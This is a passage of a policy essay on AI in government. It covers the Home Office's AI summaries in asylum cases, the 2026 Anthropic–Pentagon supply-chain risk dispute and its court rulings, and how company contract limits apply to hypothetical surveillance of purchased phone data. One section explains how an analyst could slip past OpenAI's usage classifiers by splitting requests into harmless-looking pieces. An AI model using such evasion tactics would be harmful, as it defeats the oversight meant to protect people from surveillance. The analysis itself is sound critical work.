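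The rollout hasn't visibly sped up decisions either. Open Rights Group found that from April 2026 the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. The tools may not have caused either change, since staffing and the mix of cases also affect both figures.

Critics object that the human decision depends on what the software selected. In Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove warns that a caseworker may decide on the basis of an inaccurate summary. The legal opinion, as quoted by Electronic Immigration Network, argues more broadly that both tools filter the information because they "create new text" for the caseworker instead of indexing what is already there. This objection applies to accurate summaries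 too. Judging whether Karim is telling the truth depends mostly on recognising that the brother on page 46 matters, and the software had already handled that badly before the caseworker began.

The Home Office replies that caseworkers read all the evidence. That would answer the objection if they read the transcript as carefully as they would without a summary, and if the summary did not affect how they understood it. The pilots did not test either assumption. Working conditions are also unfavourable to careful reading, since about 84% of caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey believed senior managers put quantity before quality.

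The objection is stronger for ACS than for APS, which provides references and requires caseworkers to open the source. It is also stronger for software than for a caseworker's own notes, because one model with one set of instructions may drop the same kind of detail from thousands of interviews, whereas caseworkers vary in what they overlook.

The Home Office could still save time by having ACS produce an index, with entries such as "lease: questions 71 and 118". This would help the caseworker find the relevant answers in the transcript without replacing Karim's words. The Home Office could also give two groups of caseworkers the same transcripts, remove an explanation from one group's summaries, and compare how many in each group disbelieve the claimant.

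The simplest safeguard would be to send claimants the summary along with the interview record, which they can already correct. Karim would notice within a minute that his brother was missing from the summary. Interpreters would need to translate it, and some claimants would try to add new material.

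## The Pentagon's dispute with AI companies over surveillance and automated decisions

The Home Office decides for itself how caseworkers may use OpenAI's model in asylum cases. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, tried to keep two limits on the Pentagon's use of its software, and the US government designated the company a national security risk. One court has struck down one such designation, and another court has upheld a second. Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for large-scale analysis of data about Americans.

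### How a contract term led to a blacklist

The basic facts are mostly undisputed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

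In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out.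 Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

Formal notices followed on 4 March under two statutes that define the risk differently, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Negotiations had not quite ended when the notices were issued. That morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

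### The ruling in California

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same without the speech.

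Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, Michael attributed the growing risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years while giving the company a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Hegseth had also implied that Claude was essential to national security by threatening to use the Defense Production Act.

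Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The company presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. But the Pentagon tests every new model before using it, and Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic planned sabotage.

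She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond and had broken the statute, which concerns an "adversary" that may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. MeriTalk reports that her order permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully.

### The ruling in Washington

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

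On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions. But Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear restrictions on tasks it considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

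Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical summary, reports that the majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. The majority also excused the lack of an earlier hearing because the matter was urgent, as the Iran war began within days of the dispute.

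Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). It is useful to distinguish a supplier that openly declines a task from one that secretly makes the product fail, because a customer can plan around only the first.

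The two rulings' readings of the statutes are compatible, since subversion by an adversary implies a hostility that "manipulate" may not. Their views of the Pentagon's motive are harder to reconcile. Michael's complaints about the press make it hard to accept that speech played no part, although the refusal alone might have been enough for the Pentagon to act.

### What the courts left open

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the whole federal government. On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor.

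On 18 November, the government opposed the request to rehear Anthropic's case, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by then.

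Neither court decided whether using AI for mass surveillance of Americans is legal, or whether analysing purchased data counts as surveillance. The California case concerned how the government may treat a critic, and the Washington case when it may exclude a supplier. Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the Pentagon can give the same work to another company.

### What the companies' terms cover

According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), its ordinary rules for law enforcement restrict surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, but allow some analytical work. Under its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), carefully selected government customers may be allowed to analyse foreign intelligence, but the bans on domestic surveillance, weapons and malicious cyber operations remain.

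This public page is a poor guide to what the military could do. It covers only models at Anthropic's second safety level, and the Pentagon's own terms allowed offensive cyber operations. Those terms also banned "mass surveillance of Americans", which is narrower than a ban on all domestic surveillance.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions", such as social credit systems. The published contract language allows "all lawful purposes" and ties the limits to existing rules. For intelligence work, it originally prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with the relevant laws and directives.

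On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to their agreement prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including through purchased personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

### A purchased file of phone locations

In a hypothetical case, a data broker offers the Pentagon a year of location records from 2 million phones in an American city. The records contain no names, but a phone is usually at its owner's home overnight, so software can identify most of the owners by matching the locations to an address list. Reading the records by hand would take years, but AI can turn them into a list of people.

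The Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past phone locations from a phone company. It did not decide whether an agency needs one to buy similar records on the open market, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for purchased data. A contract allowing the Pentagon to use an AI model for all lawful purposes would therefore let it analyse purchased records with the model if its lawyers took the same view.

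If an analyst asked for a list of everyone whose phone was at a protest outside a military base, a lawyer could defend the request under OpenAI's original language by arguing that records anyone can buy are not private, or that a single search for a stated purpose is not "unconstrained". The March amendment makes both arguments much harder because it mentions purchased data and prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring".

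The analyst then follows one American's phone for a month. OpenAI's amended language appears to prohibit this, but Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance probably does not, because she is tracking only one person. In a third search, she looks for foreign spies by selecting phones that often stop near a weapons laboratory. The software has to process every American's movements to find these phones, but the Pentagon could say it is not deliberately monitoring Americans.

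| Use of purchased phone records | Anthropic's Pentagon terms | OpenAI, original language | OpenAI, after 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| List Americans at a protest | Apparently banned | Arguable | Apparently banned |
| Follow one American for a month | Probably allowed if lawful | Arguable | Apparently banned |
| Search everyone's movements for foreign spies | Arguable | Probably allowed if lawful | Arguable |
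| List worshippers at a mosque abroad | Probably allowed if lawful | Probably allowed if lawful | Probably allowed if lawful |

No court has interpreted these terms, and only parts of the contracts are public. Still, the third search probably exposes the most important gap. Agencies rarely say their purpose is to watch Americans, but a search for a few foreign agents can leave them with a map of everyone's movements.

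### People on the foreign side of the line

In the last search, the broker sells the Pentagon a similar file from a foreign city, and the software lists everyone who regularly visits a mosque where a militant once preached. Each company's limits concern Americans or domestic surveillance, so none clearly protects the worshippers. OpenAI's contract refers to directives that require a "defined foreign intelligence purpose" for handling private information, but finding militants would easily qualify.

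Foreign intelligence agencies exist to spy on other countries, and a government can arrest people at home far more easily than abroad. These facts justify some different rules for foreign intelligence, but they don't make it fair to treat a whole congregation as suspects. The consequences may be worse abroad, where a list can be used in military targeting. The worshippers cannot vote out the officials responsible and would have little chance of challenging the list in an American court.

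OpenAI's amended language also leaves out some people in the United States. It refers to "U.S. persons", which generally means citizens and permanent residents, so it does not clearly protect a foreign student in Chicago. The reported "Catch and Revoke" checks on student visa holders make this a realistic concern.

Phone records don't show nationality either. If 1% of the 2 million phones in the foreign city belong to Americans, software that recognises 95% of those 20,000 phones would still leave 1,000 in the analysis. Anthropic warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A ban on profiling whole communities without individual grounds for suspicion would protect Americans and foreigners without requiring the Pentagon to guess who is American. It would also make some legitimate searches for unknown militants harder.

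### Decisions that no rule reserves for a person

The published contract wording is narrower than OpenAI's third limit, which sounds like a ban on automated decisions about people. The model may not "assume other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under law, regulation or Pentagon policy. If no such rule requires human approval, the clause does not apply.

Suppose a military base wants to withdraw passes from 300 of its 10,000 civilian workers, and a model grades each worker's loyalty from employment records and public posts. The contract's clause allows the model to cancel the passes automatically unless Pentagon policy requires an officer to approve every withdrawal. OpenAI's stated limit appears to rule out automatic cancellation even without such a policy.

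Even if the officer must approve the names, this may not help the workers much, because the contract language sets no minimum amount of checking, so the officer could approve all 300 without properly checking them.

The clause on weapons has the same structure. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever existing rules require human control, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every shot. OpenAI relies more on a technical limit here. It provides the model only through the cloud and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. Cloud-only access is an obstacle for a drone whose signal an enemy can jam, but less of one for a drone with a reliable connection.

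OpenAI also claims that the limits will still apply if the law changes, because the contract refers to current rules. The published text supports this claim for the weapons directive, which it cites with a date. It gives no cut-off date for the rules that require human approval, so outsiders can't confirm that a later policy wouldn't change that limit. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle this.

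### Whether a company would notice a breach

Anthropic could not have enforced its limits on Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring tool gives them, and the tool cannot block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits are purely contractual. Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only from the Pentagon, a contractor, a whistleblower or the press.

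Even asking questions carried a risk for Anthropic, as Michael's memo complained that its leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He later explained that the complaint referred to a comment an executive had made to a software supplier. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the government identified no attempt to stop it.

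OpenAI is in a better position, at least on paper. It runs its own safety software in the cloud, can update the classifiers that check how people use the model, and will have employees with security clearances working alongside the government. It claims these measures let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits.

That claim is probably too strong. An analyst could paste in 500 device numbers and ask which ones travel together, and nothing in the request would show whether the owners are Americans or where the data came from. She could also split the work into small requests that look harmless and combine the results in other software. If breaches are rare, most of the classifiers' flags will probably be false alarms.

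Employees who know what the analyst is working on would have a better chance of noticing. They could object internally, and OpenAI could end the contract, but secrecy law would limit what they could tell the public. A useful record would therefore include the data's source and purpose and be accessible to someone outside the Pentagon and the company.

The Washington ruling makes this kind of oversight a legal risk for the company that keeps it. The majority found that Anthropic could manipulate Claude through training and future versions, even though it had no control over the model after deployment. OpenAI keeps more control after deployment. Its agreement with the Pentagon makes a designation unlikely for now, but if the two came into dispute, the software OpenAI uses to enforce its limits could become evidence against it.

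### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions go ahead. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but not a software company's chief executive. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The group filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

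Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. An officer under missile attack cannot wait for a company's lawyers, which is a strong objection to restrictions that a supplier could change during an operation. But a limit agreed in advance gives the Pentagon time to find another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

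A requirement that uses be "lawful" is also a less reliable limit than it sounds. The Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide first whether a secret programme is legal, and people whose data was bought may never learn that they could challenge that decision.

The companies can reasonably refuse work that they think their products do badly. Anthropic knows how often Claude fails, and the Pentagon can test Anthropic's claims about weapons. Anthropic's ban on surveillance is different because Claude might do that work very well. The ban is a moral judgement about what the law should prohibit, so the Pentagon's objection that nobody elected Anthropic is stronger there. Contract limits are also unstable. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in private negotiations, and OpenAI improved its published language within three days.

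The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court by joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the EFF thinks legislatures should set the limits on surveillance, so that people's privacy does not depend on what a company negotiates. These positions are compatible because a company can have the right to refuse a contract even if it is not the best protector of the public.

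A law would protect purchased phone records better than either company's terms. If Congress required a warrant to search Americans' location data, the rule would bind every agency and supplier, whether an analyst used a language model or a simple database. But Congress may act slowly or choose weak limits, and American legislators have little electoral reason to protect a mosque abroad. Until Congress acts, a company's refusal is a useful but temporary protection, provided the government cannot punish the company for refusing.

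*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a forum post by someone who attended the July hearing in California, reports that Congress has considered a defence bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Such a law would protect the supplier, but it would not by itself stop the Pentagon from buying Americans' phone records and analysing them with another company's model.
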